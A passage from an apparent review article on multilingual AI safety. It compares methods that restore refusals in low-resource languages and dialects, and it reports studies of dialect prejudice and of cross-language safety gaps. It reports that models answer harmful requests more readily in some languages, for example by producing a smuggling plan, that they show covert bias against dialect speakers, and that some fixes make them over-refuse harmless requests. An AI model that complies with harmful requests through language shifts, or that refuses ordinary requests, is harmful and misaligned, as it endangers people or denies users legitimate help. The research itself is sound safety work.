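With the target-language examples, the models on average refused 67.2% of harmful requests, up from 43.9%, and 12.7% of harmless ones, up from 9.9%. Gemma refused 90.8% of harmful requests, close to its rate of 94.5% in high-resource languages. Qwen refused 62.7%, compared with 85.6% in high-resource languages, and Llama refused 48.0%, compared with 83.5%.

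Aziz and colleagues compare the gate with two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, which they adapted to the same data. CAST had a mean selectivity of 33.6 and AdaSteer 6.8. With their original training data, they averaged about 31 and 29. The unmodified models averaged 34.0, so neither method improved selectivity with either dataset, and the gate's large lead is partly due to their poor results.

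With high-resource data alone, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 32.5% to 24.3%, probably because of the last step. When the gate misclassifies a harmful request as harmless, it removes whatever refusal signal the request had, so a badly placed threshold can be more dangerous than no gate.

Even with the target-language examples, the gate fails in two ways. It may miss the harm, or it may flag the request and add the direction without producing a refusal. These are the outcomes for all harmful requests in the six languages:

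| Model | Flagged and refused | Flagged, not refused | Missed but refused | Missed, not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.2% | 25.3% | 3.4% | 12.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7% | 26.2% | 6.3% | 25.9% |

Nearly all of Gemma's remaining failures are classifier errors, which a better threshold might fix. In two thirds of Qwen's failures and half of Llama's, the classifier was correct. Some of these may need only stronger steering, since the steering strength λ comes from high-resource languages and low-resource ones need a larger value. Others may be garbled answers counted as non-refusals.

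The gate also worked on IndoSafety, a set of harmful requests in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau that native speakers wrote or edited. Refusal of these requests rose from 6.0% to 68.1% in Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% in Llama. Steering every request, regardless of the classifier's decision, added only two to four points, so missed detections don't explain most of the harmful requests that Qwen and Llama still failed to refuse.

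Scores on the multilingual exam Global-MMLU hardly changed, which Aziz and colleagues take as a sign that the gate does no damage. But the models' scores were near chance to begin with, so they had little room to fall.

*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* uses no target-language examples and no classifier. It computes a refusal direction v of length 1 from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English requests, then sets a minimum α for how far every activation h extends along it:

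h′ = h + max(0, α − h · v) v

If α is 10, an activation that extends 4 units along v gets 6 more, and one that already extends 12 stays the same. Because the rule applies to every request, it can easily make the model refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests in Igala rose by 81 percentage points, but it also refused every harmless one. At the strongest setting for Qwen2.5-7B, refusal of harmful requests in Hausa rose from 4% to 55%, but the model also refused 50% of harmless requests. The results were better in Igala, where it refused 51% of harmful requests and 6% of harmless ones.

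The strongest result is for Llama-3.1-70B, which went from refusing no harmful requests in Yoruba and Igala to refusing all of them. However, the study did not measure how often this model refused harmless requests. Its evidence that the model kept its abilities is a "near-zero" change in output probabilities, but the reported changes are 2.6 to 3.5, above the paper's own limit of 2.5.

Some of the paper's other figures are also doubtful. It reports that refusals in Igbo on Llama-3-8B rose by 80 points from 30%, which is impossible because the new rate would be 110%. It also reports that steering made Arabic less safe on every model, and attributes this to a geometric mismatch with English. But it puts Qwen's refusal rate in Arabic without steering at 11%, while Aziz and colleagues found 82.5% for a Qwen2.5-7B model on a different set of requests. The paper's count may have missed refusals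 written in Arabic.

In a manual check of 128 responses, 92% of the 70B model's apparent refusals in Yoruba and 84% of those in Igala were genuine. In the smaller models, most apparent refusals expressed uncertainty about the language. English steering made those models decline, but mostly not because they had identified harm.

### Editing the weights

A developer who can change a model's weights doesn't need to intervene on each request. Liang and colleagues calculate a small permanent change to the weights that feed the model's safety neurons. The edit should make harmful requests in weaker languages activate those neurons as English ones do, while leaving harmless requests alone. In symbols, they choose the change Δ that minimises:

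‖XΔ − D‖² + γ‖SΔ‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

X contains the layer's inputs for harmful requests in the weaker languages, and S contains those for harmless requests. D is the gap between the English activations and the current ones. The three terms penalise, in order, any part of that gap left after the edit, any effect on harmless requests, and the size of the edit. Limiting the rank of Δ restricts the edit to a few directions.

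Suppose a neuron has a single weight of 0.5. A harmful Bengali request gives it an input of 2, so its output is 1, while the English output is 5. Closing this gap of 4 would require increasing the weight by 2. But if harmless requests give an input of 1 and γ is 1, the best compromise (ignoring the third term) is to increase the weight by 1.6. This raises the Bengali output to 4.2, but also raises the harmless output by 1.6. Real layers have many inputs, which makes it easier to find changes that affect one kind of request and not the other.

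The full problem has an exact solution, so the edit requires no training run. Liang and colleagues tested it on 313 harmful requests, machine-translated from English into seven languages. Unsafe answers from Qwen2.5-7B fell from 98 to 60 in Bengali and from 48 to 24 in Hebrew. In Llama-3.2-3B they fell from 110 to 65 in Bengali but rose from 39 to 46 in Hebrew. They also rose slightly in Hebrew in the 1B version, although the paper describes the reductions as consistent.

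The choice of example texts can matter more than the mathematics of the edit. When the researchers left out one of their two sets of examples for Llama-3.2-1B, the share of unsafe answers rose to 69%, from 28% before any edit, and accuracy on multilingual math problems fell from 18.6% to 0.1%.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues train the English safety neurons instead of calculating an edit. They took 802 English jailbreak requests with safe responses, translated them, and ran ordinary fine-tuning with almost all of the model frozen:

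new weights = old weights − η × (M ⊙ gradient)

Here η is the step size and M is a mask that is 1 for the weights of English safety neurons and 0 for the rest, so training changes less than 0.6% of the model. This is meant to make requests in other languages use more of the neurons that already support refusal in English. The average rate of harmful answers across languages on MultiJail fell from 31.5% to 2.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 19.9% to 8.8% in Qwen3-8B and from 10.9% to 1.6% in Gemma-2-9B.

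Training only on high-resource data was unreliable. It reduced Llama's rate of harmful answers to 11.0% but raised Gemma's to 23.5%, so much of the improvement came from the translated examples. But a model didn't need translated examples in every language. When the researchers left Bengali out of the training data, Llama's rate of harmful answers in Bengali still fell from around 70% to about 14%.

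Restricting training to so few weights mainly protected ordinary ability. Training all of Llama's weights lowered the rate of harmful answers almost as much, to 3.8%, but doing the same to Gemma cut its score on one ability test from 79.0% to 12.9%. The comparison with other methods is less trustworthy, because several of those methods have identical rows of results for different models or different tests. The paper's only evidence about refusals of harmless requests is example conversations.

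*Soteria* (2025) also changes a small part of the model, but it selects attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. It adjusts the parameters of the half of these heads that matter most across languages. *Soteria* reports fewer unsafe answers in both high- and low-resource languages.

### Training languages to agree

Further training can aim directly at the agreement between languages that English-only safety training fails to produce. The method of Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, needs safe and unsafe responses in only one language, plus translations of the requests. It adds a second loss to ordinary preference training:

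total loss = preference loss + λ × consistency loss

For the consistency loss, the model reads one request in several languages. A small trainable layer converts each final-token activation into a vector of length 1, and the vectors form the columns of a matrix. The matrix has singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, in decreasing order, which measure how much the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular axes. If all the vectors lie on one line, only σ₁ is above zero. The loss rewards this:

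consistency loss = −log [exp(σ₁/τ) / Σ exp(σⱼ/τ)]

With two languages whose vectors have a non-negative cosine similarity c, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). For τ = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 at c = 0 to 0.34 at c = 0.8 and 0.22 at c = 1. Training therefore pushes the vectors for the English and Swahili versions of a request to point in the same direction.

These are the shares of safe responses on Bu and colleagues' main test, before training, after English preference training, and after the same training with the consistency loss:

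| Model and language | Before | English training | With consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 93.3% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bengali | 53.3% | 70.6% | 95.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili | 6.1% | 7.2% | 92.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Pashto | 41.1% | 48.7% | 95.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Kurdish | 18.9% | 16.6% | 95.0% |

The gains extended to five languages outside the training data, where Qwen's rate of harmful answers on MultiJail fell from 8.1% to 0.5%, compared with 3.6% after English training alone.

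However, the consistency loss doesn't keep different requests apart. A model that represented every request in the same direction, harmful or not, would satisfy it perfectly. The preference loss may prevent this, but the main results don't include how often the models refuse harmless requests, which would be the most direct check. Scores on a multilingual exam are a partial check. Qwen's fell from 55.2% to 52.7%, while Gemma's rose from 49.3% to 54.6%. Applying the consistency loss at the last layer improved safety the most, while applying it at middle layers was better for multilingual exam scores.

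One result in the same study doesn't fit the competence hypothesis well. English preference training raised the average share of safe responses by 16 points in the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5, 10 in the 3B version and 7 in the 7B version. The larger models presumably understand more of the languages, yet they gained less. The 70B Llama model also gained less from English training in the experiments on European languages.

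Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, compare the model's preferences in each language. They define the reward gap as how much more probable the model finds a safe response than an unsafe one:

gap = (log-probability of safe response / its length) − (log-probability of unsafe response / its length)

Dividing by length matters because refusals are usually short. Llama-3.1-8B's average gap was 1.58 in English, which means a typical token in the safe response was about 4.9 times as probable as one in the unsafe response. In Swahili the gap was 0.05, so the two were almost equally probable.

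The training loss has two parts:

loss = (β × gap in target language − gap in English)² + ‖h − h₀‖²

The first part pulls each language's gap towards the English gap, which comes from a frozen copy of the model. With β = 1, the average Swahili gap of 0.05 would give (0.05 − 1.58)², or 2.34, and raising that gap to 1.0 would reduce this to 0.34. The second part penalizes changes in how the model represents English, where h is the activation for the English request and h₀ is its value in the frozen copy.

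Zhao and colleagues trained with a new loss on only 100 preference pairs, machine-translated into six languages. Llama's average rate of harmful answers on MultiJail fell from 31.9% to 6.0%, while ordinary preference training on the same data reduced it to 14.7%. In Swahili, the new loss reduced the rate from 37.8% to 10.8%, while ordinary training reduced it only to 37.1%. These rates also count irrelevant answers as successful attacks, so part of the improvement may come from replacing irrelevant answers with refusals. General ability in the target languages changed little, apart from a rise in math scores.

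The target has to come from a language in which the model is already safe. Using the Bengali gap instead of the English one raised the average rate well above its starting value, to 58.2%. Qwen2.5 did better with Chinese than with English, so English isn't always the best choice.

Other researchers got mixed results when they reran the method. Liang and colleagues found that it reduced unsafe Bengali answers from Qwen2.5-7B from 98 to 25 out of 313, and to 11 when combined with their weight edit. But it increased unsafe Hebrew answers from Llama-3.2-1B from 109 to 135. In Bu and colleagues' rerun on Qwen, 4.4% of Swahili responses were safe on their main test, compared with 99.7% on MultiJail. Different requests alone probably don't explain that gap. The two tests may also treat unusable answers differently.

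### Translating the reasoning

Many newer models write a reasoning trace before they answer, often in English even when the user writes in another language. These models could fail in another way, by reasoning correctly about the harm and then giving an answer that contradicts that reasoning.

Al Sahili (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt*, tested whether the language of the traces in safety training matters. The experiment fine-tuned a 1.5B reasoning model on about 1,000 safety examples and measured the average share of safe responses in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi:

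| Safety data | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| All in English | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated requests, English reasoning | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Translated requests and reasoning | 82.6% | 84.2% |

Most of the improvement in Al Sahili's study came from translating the requests. Translating the reasoning traces added only two points on one test and one point on the other, although Al Sahili concludes that it matters. The study was a five-week project that used one small model and an automatic judge.

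A larger study also suggests that the content of the reasoning trace isn't the main problem. In *ACTR*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the traces that models wrote for requests in six languages other than English with the traces the same models wrote for the English versions. The average rate of harmful answers barely changed, from 16.1% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B and from 8.4% to 8.0% in Gemma4-12B.

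They therefore trained the models to make their answers agree with their traces. A judge model gave a reward of 1 if the answer took the same stance as the reasoning, even if both were unsafe, and 0 otherwise. The training changed only neurons that mattered more when the model reasoned before answering. The average rate of harmful answers on MultiJail across English, Chinese, Korean and Bengali fell from 12.9% to 1.9% in Qwen and from 7.7% to 1.0% in Gemma. In Swahili, which was not in the training data, Qwen's rate fell from 62.9% to 1.3%.

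The control experiment shows why testing on harmless requests is essential. Training the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered Qwen's average rate of harmful answers to 1.9%, compared with 1.6% for the selected neurons. But on XSTest, it raised refusals of harmless requests from 4.4% to 52.0%, while training the selected neurons raised them only to 6.4%.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Access needed | Target-language data | Refusals of harmless requests | Ordinary ability | Languages tested |
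|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot gate | Activations | 64 labelled requests | 9.9% to 12.7% | Unchanged, on an exam near chance level | Six low-resource languages, plus Indonesian and three related languages |
| Refusal anchoring | Activations | None | From none to all, by model and language | English exam down 0.3 to 1.0 points, mostly at weaker settings | Yoruba, Igbo, Igala, Hausa, Swahili, Arabic |
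| Sparse weight editing | Weights | Translated harmful and harmless requests | Not in main results | Down by up to 2.5 points | Eight, including Bengali and Hebrew |
| Shared safety neurons | Weights and training | 802 translated requests with safe responses | Examples only | Changed by about a point | English and others, including Bengali and Nepali |
| Consistency loss | Training | Translated requests | Not in main results | Multilingual exam down 2.5 or up 5.4 points | Fifteen, including Pashto and Kurdish |
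| Reward gap | Training | 100 translated preference pairs | Not in main results | Exam scores down by less than a point | English and six others, including Bengali and Swahili |
| Translated reasoning | Training | About 1,000 translated examples | Not reported | Not reported | English, Thai, Spanish, French, Hindi |
| Agreement of reasoning and answer | Training | Up to 700 translated requests | 4.4% to 6.4% (Qwen), unchanged (Gemma) | Average scores up slightly | Eleven, including Nepali and Swahili |

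The gate has the best evidence of selective refusal in low-resource languages, because Aziz and colleagues tested both harmful and harmless requests in all six. Reported rates of harmful answers are much lower with the training methods, often below 5%, but for most of them it isn't clear how much of that comes from the model being more cautious about all requests, including harmless ones. Someone who can only send text to a closed model can't use any of these methods, although the company that runs the model could.

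### What a successful repair implies about competence

Sixty-four examples are too few to teach a model Khmer, so if they restore most of the missing refusals, the model must already have had most of what it needed, and low competence wasn't the whole obstacle. This is clearest for Gemma. A Gemma classifier calibrated on one of the six low-resource languages scored an average F1 of 0.91 on the other five, the same as on its own language. Examples that work equally well in an unrelated language probably correct a threshold rather than add language knowledge. Llama scored 0.80 on the same language and 0.63 on the others, so its problem seems more specific to each language.

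This argument has the same weakness as the AUC results, because the harmless requests were everyday tasks and the gate may partly detect topics. If the gate still distinguished harmful from harmless requests on the same topics, the case against the strong form of the competence hypothesis would be much stronger.

The training results are weaker evidence, because translated requests could improve a model's grasp of a language as well as its safety. But a few hundred requests are very little text, and a better grasp of the training languages would not easily explain the gains in languages left out of training. However, there is no count of how many harmless Swahili requests Qwen refused, so the drop in its harmful Swahili answers may partly reflect a general reluctance to answer in that language.

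The failed repairs are more consistent with low competence, since steering can make a model refuse a request but can't make it understand the request. After calibration, selectivity in Amharic was still only 21.8 in Qwen and 23.9 in Llama. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 87.2% of harmful requests but also 48.6% of harmless ones, about nine points more than without the gate. The smaller models' expressions of uncertainty in African languages also seem to reflect low competence.

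Too little steering or a badly fitted direction could also explain some of these failures. A lack of competence would be the more likely cause if the failures occurred mostly on requests the model couldn't summarise.

### Whether English norms come with English safety

A method that uses English behaviour as the target also copies the judgements about harm reflected in that behaviour. Zhang, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their approach risks enforcing "anglocentric safety norms on diverse cultures" and recommend cultural checks before anyone uses it.

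Zhao and colleagues reply that safety guidelines are universal principles, citing the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, and say they don't aim to impose any culture's standards. This is reasonable for requests such as how to build a bomb. But a company can apply its policy to every user whether or not people in different places agree about insults, religion or politics, so these policies don't show that they do.

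Another reply is that the target doesn't have to be English. Qwen2.5 did better with Chinese as the target, but using Chinese only changes whose norms the other languages receive. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which is about factual knowledge rather than safety, distinguishes methods that pull other languages towards English from methods based on agreement among all of them. Applied to safety, agreement would give no language a special role, but if speakers of one language see a request differently, the norms shared by twenty others could override theirs.

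The few-shot gate can use more local judgement, because native speakers could choose its 64 examples. On IndoSafety requests about specifically Indonesian sensitivities, the gate's classifiers missed about 3%, so directions learned from high-resource languages can detect at least some local harms. But the harmless requests in that test were translated everyday tasks, so the test didn't show whether the gate would also flag an ordinary question about Indonesian religion or separatism.

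## Dialects, local culture and value judgements

Models that refuse unreliably in Amharic or Yoruba usually also understand those languages poorly, so it is hard to tell which problem causes the other. Dialects of English, varieties of Indonesian and a well-resourced language such as Korean are better test cases, because many models read them well. If competence were the only limit on safety training, a model's values should hardly change when a user switches from standard English to a dialect the model understands.

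### Prejudice against African American English

The best-known evidence that models' judgements change with dialect comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers gave twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and translations of the same tweets into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They then compared how likely the models were to continue phrases such as "a person who says this tends to be" with adjectives like "lazy" and "intelligent". The prompts never mentioned race. The published figures also include a second set of tweets whose meanings did not match across the two dialects, but both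 sets gave similar results.

The adjectives that the models linked to African American English were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that psychologists have recorded, including those from the 1930s. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were asked about African Americans by name, their top adjectives were all positive. The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where a defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1% of the time. In hypothetical first-degree murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers.

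The comparison of model sizes bears most directly on the competence hypothesis. Larger models predicted text in African American English better, so they were more competent in the dialect. They also showed less prejudice when race was named, but their covert prejudice against speakers of the dialect was stronger.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the stereotypes the models stated openly rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The average for covert stereotypes went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues also suggest that feedback training strengthens covert prejudice, but that increase was not statistically significant either. It is safer to conclude that the training improved what the models said about a named group and did not change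 their covert stereotypes.

This looks like mismatched generalization, since the models could read the dialect but their safety training did not extend to it. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. But even in standard English, the models may have learned only how to answer questions about race, and not a general value of equal treatment that could apply to dialect.

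### Dialect in later models

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, repeated the test on ten open-weight models, with adjectives that a landlord, neighbour or roommate might use. They added two Nigerian varieties, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Each adjective gets a score:

q = log P(adjective | dialect text) − log P(adjective | standard American text)

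A score of 0.18 means the adjective is about 20% more probable after the dialect text, because e^0.18 is 1.20. For African American English, negative adjectives averaged +0.154 and positive ones −0.117. These effects are small, less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and only modestly larger than the effects of swapping trivial facts, such as whether a person likes red or blue. But the direction was consistent, with negative adjectives becoming more probable in nine of the ten models when they assessed a neighbour and in all ten when they assessed a roommate.

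The evidence on Nigerian Pidgin is weaker than the paper suggests. Negative adjectives rose by 0.123 on average, but positive ones also rose in all three settings, by 0.06 to 0.10. For a roommate, "loud" and "quiet" gained almost equally. This looks more like uncertainty about what to predict after unfamiliar text than a stereotype. Some individual words are harder to explain this way, such as "foreign", which became more than twice as probable for a neighbour who wrote in Pidgin. Nigerian Standard English drew fewer negative adjectives than American English did, so the models do not treat every Nigerian variety negatively.

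Abdullah and Orji also report a correlation of 0.92 between how hard a variety is for the models to predict and how negative its adjectives are. This seems to favour competence as an explanation, but the correlation rests on only four varieties, one of which is standard American English, whose score is zero by definition. With four points, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about one time in 13. Even if the correlation holds, it doesn't contradict the earlier result on size, because it compares dialects within the same models, while the earlier result compared different models on the same dialect.

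*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) paired sentences in seven regional dialects, including Bavarian, with standard German. Every model tested was biased against dialect speakers, and more so when the prompt said that the person spoke a dialect than when it only showed the person using one. Bias against African Americans followed the opposite pattern. A likely reason is that developers trained their models to be careful about race in America and didn't consider German dialect speakers. If so, even the reduction in overt bias covers only the groups that developers had in mind.

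The size of the bias also depends on how researchers test for it. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the author of each tweet either alone or next to its standard English counterpart, and the bias was larger in direct comparison. Testing a model on one text at a time could therefore understate its bias when it ranks job applicants against each other.

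These studies measure attitudes. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) measures refusals, and reports that dialect brings them close to zero. The study asked Gemma-3-12B to complete 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics, with only the instruction written in dialect. The large drop is relative to prompts in which the user stated a race and a job. A more natural baseline is plain standard English with no stated identity. With those prompts, the model failed to complete 95 sentences in ways the study calls soft refusals, compared with 116 in African American English and 16 in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. So African American English did not lower refusals. Most of these failures weren't about safety either. Typically, the model asked the user for the full prompt. Only 38 of the 1,743 failures in the whole experiment were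 explicit refusals on policy grounds. The study also used only one instruction per dialect, so it can't separate the effect of Singlish from the effect of that particular sentence.

### Formal, colloquial and regional speech in Indonesia

Harmful requests are a more direct test of safety training, and the IndoSafety dataset, on which Aziz and colleagues tried their gate, has the same 500 in five varieties. Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *IndoSafety*, tested ten models on them. Colloquial Indonesian is the everyday form of the national language, while Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau are separate regional languages. These are the shares of unsafe answers for six of the ten models, as judged by GPT-4o (a dash means that the researchers left the language out because the model doesn't support it):

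| Model | Formal | Colloquial | Javanese | Sundanese | Minangkabau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.4% | 4.8% | – | – | – |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 13.6% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 10.0% | 11.0% | 11.6% | 19.2% |
| SEA-LION v3 | 11.0% | 14.0% | 25.0% | 25.8% | – |
| SahabatAI | 13.6% | 19.8% | 26.6% | 34.8% | – |
| Sailor2-8B | 40.2% | 32.8% | 39.2% | 35.6% | – |

Eight of the ten models were less safe in colloquial than in formal Indonesian, but the gap was mostly three points or less, which could be chance for a single model. The regional languages made a bigger difference, especially for SEA-LION and SahabatAI. So far this is what the competence hypothesis predicts.

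The comparison between models is not. Developers built SEA-LION and Sailor2 for Southeast Asia and SahabatAI for Indonesia, so these models should understand Indonesian at least as well as general models of their size. Yet all three were less safe in formal Indonesian than Gemma-2-9B. SahabatAI is the most telling case because, going by its full name, it is itself a version of Gemma 2 9B with further pretraining. It gave about three times as many unsafe answers in formal Indonesian as Google's own chat version, and four times as many in colloquial. Its developers probably started from a model without Google's safety training or weakened that training along the way. Either way, more Indonesian did not make it safer. (SeaLLMs-v3, another regional model, did well, at 7.2% in formal Indonesian, so regional models aren't bound to be unsafe.)

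Safety training carried over well between the varieties. Azmi and colleagues fine-tuned Sailor2 on 2,014 harmful requests with safe answers, all in formal Indonesian. Out of 500 requests in each variety, unsafe answers fell as follows:

| Variety | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal Indonesian | 201 | 35 | 83% |
| Colloquial Indonesian | 164 | 29 | 82% |
| Javanese | 196 | 45 | 77% |
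| Sundanese | 178 | 45 | 75% |

Scores on six Indonesian ability tests fell by at most 0.9 points. The slightly smaller gains in Javanese and Sundanese are consistent with the competence hypothesis. But the study didn't include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so part of the improvement may be general caution. The training and test requests also came from the same collection.

### Literal and localised requests

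A translated request can sound foreign even when every word is right. If models had learned to react to typically English phrasing, the localised requests that Oppong and colleagues tested should activate the English refusal direction less than the literal translations do.

Localising requests has a small effect that varies by language. In Hausa and Twi, localised requests retained less of the English refusal signal in all three models for which the study gives full figures. The largest change was in Hausa on Qwen2.5, from 1.0% to −2.2%. In Amharic and Swahili, the signal fell slightly in two models and rose in the third. The chance that a model would begin with a stock refusal phrase also barely changed. It stayed at 0.23% in Twi and rose from 3.57% to 3.95% in Hausa, although the weaker signal in the activations would suggest a fall.

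These results can't separate the effect of cultural phrasing from the effect of poor comprehension. The native speakers who read the answers found that models often misunderstood both the literal and the localised requests, and in several cases the literal version conveyed the purpose more reliably. Localised phrases may be harder for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to understand in these four languages. Repeating the experiment on a model fluent in Swahili would be a much better test of whether safety training depends on English phrasing.

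### The same threat in English and Korean

*ROK-FORTRESS*, from Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, comes closer, because large models handle Korean well. It covers weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information. Of its 1,235 tasks, 670 have four versions, with an American and a Korean setting each written in both English and Korean. For instance, a request about an American military site becomes one about a comparable Korean site. The other 565 tasks have no national setting, so their versions differ only in language.

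Experts wrote up to seven yes-or-no questions per task about whether an answer contains a particular piece of harmful information, with a weight w from 1 to 3 for severity. A refusal scores zero, and any other answer scores:

harm score = 100 × (sum of w for the questions answered yes) / (sum of w for all questions)

If a task has three questions with weights 1, 2 and 3, and an answer contains the first two items, it scores 100 × 3/6, or 50.

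Across 14 models, harm scores were about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, and about 4 points lower in a Korean setting than in an American one. On the tasks without a national setting, 12 of the 14 models scored lower in Korean, and Mistral Large 3 scored 28 points lower. Even models from Korean companies, such as HyperCLOVA X and K-EXAONE, scored significantly lower in Korean, and poor Korean is unlikely to explain that.

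How the researchers developed the prompts explains part of this. Experts had refined many of them against American models, using elaborate framing to draw out harmful answers, and such framing may work less well when translated. The researchers therefore reduced every task to a short, direct request and counted how often models complied. The average difference between the languages shrank to 0.9 points, but groups of models differed in opposite directions. The five closed models (from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points. The five open models from outside Korea complied more often in Korean, by 6.0 points. Of the four Korean models, HyperCLOVA X and Kanana 2 complied less often in Korean, and the other two showed almost no difference.

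Competence doesn't easily explain why two groups of large models that all read Korean show effects with opposite signs. Differences in what developers trained their models to do fit the results better, although *ROK-FORTRESS* has no information on the developers' data and can't confirm this explanation.

It is also unclear how far the closed models judge better in Korean and how far they are just more cautious. Refusals of the harmless counterparts also rose in Korean, in some cases to about double the English rate. But in 12 of the 14 models, harm scores were lower in Korean even among answers that weren't refusals. Shorter answers don't seem to explain this. Korean answers had about half as many characters as English ones, but a Korean character stands for a whole syllable, and the Korean answers were longer in tokens. The automatic judges also agreed less with people in Korean. On a sample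 of 97 tasks that people labelled, harm scores were again lower in Korean for all five models, but the difference was significant for only two.

*ROK-FORTRESS* cites a contrary result from CAGE, a test with broader categories of harm, in which culturally adapted Korean requests drew more harmful answers than direct translations. CAGE used a model to write its requests and counted every success equally, so both results may be right for the harms they cover.

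### Moral dilemmas

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) tests value judgements other than refusal. Jin and colleagues asked 19 models, in more than 100 languages, whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The potential victims differ in number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and in whether they are humans or animals. The dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected some 40 million human answers from over 200 countries and territories. The researchers could therefore compare a model's choices in each language with those of people from places where that language is spoken.

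The models' agreement with people varied considerably between languages, so a model does not apply one fixed set of moral preferences everywhere. The standard used to judge the models matters more here than the size of the variation. A model that gave its English answers in every language would be perfectly consistent but would still disagree with many of the people it was talking to. Matching the local average isn't clearly right either, because if people somewhere prefer to save the rich, few would want a model to learn that. The human participants were also volunteers on a website, and speakers of Spanish or Arabic live in many countries with different views.

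### Failed transfer or local difference

A difference between languages counts as failed transfer only if the right answer is the same in both. It clearly is for the letter that falsely accuses a colleague of theft, and for a verdict that depends on the defendant's grammar. Local custom also doesn't justify the difference in one *ROK-FORTRESS* example, where Llama 4 Maverick refused to help plan smuggling from Mexico to the United States but produced a plan for the same crime between China and Korea.

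In other cases a difference may be justified. Claude Opus 4.5 answered a request about acquiring an untraceable gun in Dallas, but refused when the city was Incheon, citing local law. The answer about Dallas may well have been the mistake, but a model is right to consider local law. The four-version design helps identify justified differences because they should depend mostly on the setting. A question about Incheon should get the same answer in English as in Korean. The effect of language was about two and a half times as large as the effect of setting, so local law and custom can't account for most of the gap. The language of a request hints at where the user lives, but that is a weak reason to treat otherwise identical requests differently.

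IndoSafety has harder cases. About a quarter of its requests concern Indonesian sensitivities, and under its guidelines a model should refuse to argue for the separation of a region and never present supernatural claims as scientifically proven. The rule about supernatural claims would be uncontroversial in most countries, but the rule about separatism is a political judgement. Most British users would think a chatbot was broken if it declined to write an essay for Scottish independence, and some people in Papua, where there is a long-running independence movement, would think the same if it declined to write one for Papuan independence. Native speakers checked these requests, but a few checkers cannot settle what a country of more than 280 million people considers harmful.

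The choice of labels changes the measured result. Suppose a model refuses all 50 requests that English speakers call harmful and none of the 50 that they call harmless, so its refusal selectivity is 100. Suppose also that local people would move five requests from each group to the other. By their labels, the model refuses 45 of 50 harmful requests and 5 of 50 harmless ones, so its selectivity is 90 − 10, or 80, even though its grasp of the language is the same. If the test kept the English labels, the score would still be 100.

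Knowing local norms is a kind of competence, so the competence hypothesis could explain some of these failures as gaps in that knowledge. Researchers could test this by asking a model how most Indonesians would regard a request, and then sending it the request. A wrong prediction would suggest that the model lacks this knowledge. If the model predicted the local view correctly but still followed the English one, training it on more Indonesian text would probably not help, and its developer would have to decide whose judgement it should follow.

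## Images, speech, code and encoded text

A harmful request means the same thing whether a user types it, says it aloud or photographs it on a sheet of paper, so local norms can't explain why a model would refuse one version and answer another. These domains can also separate weak competence from scarce safety training, which tend to occur together in low-resource languages. A model may read printed text in a photograph or follow speech very well despite having had almost no safety training on either.

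### How images and sound reach a text model

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) describes the usual design of models that accept images. An encoder turns the image into vectors, a projector converts the vectors into the format a language model uses for its tokens, and the language model processes these image tokens together with the user's text. Audio models attach a speech encoder in much the same way. The language model has normally had safety training on text, and developers add little safety training on images, partly because harmful images are harder to collect than harmful sentences.

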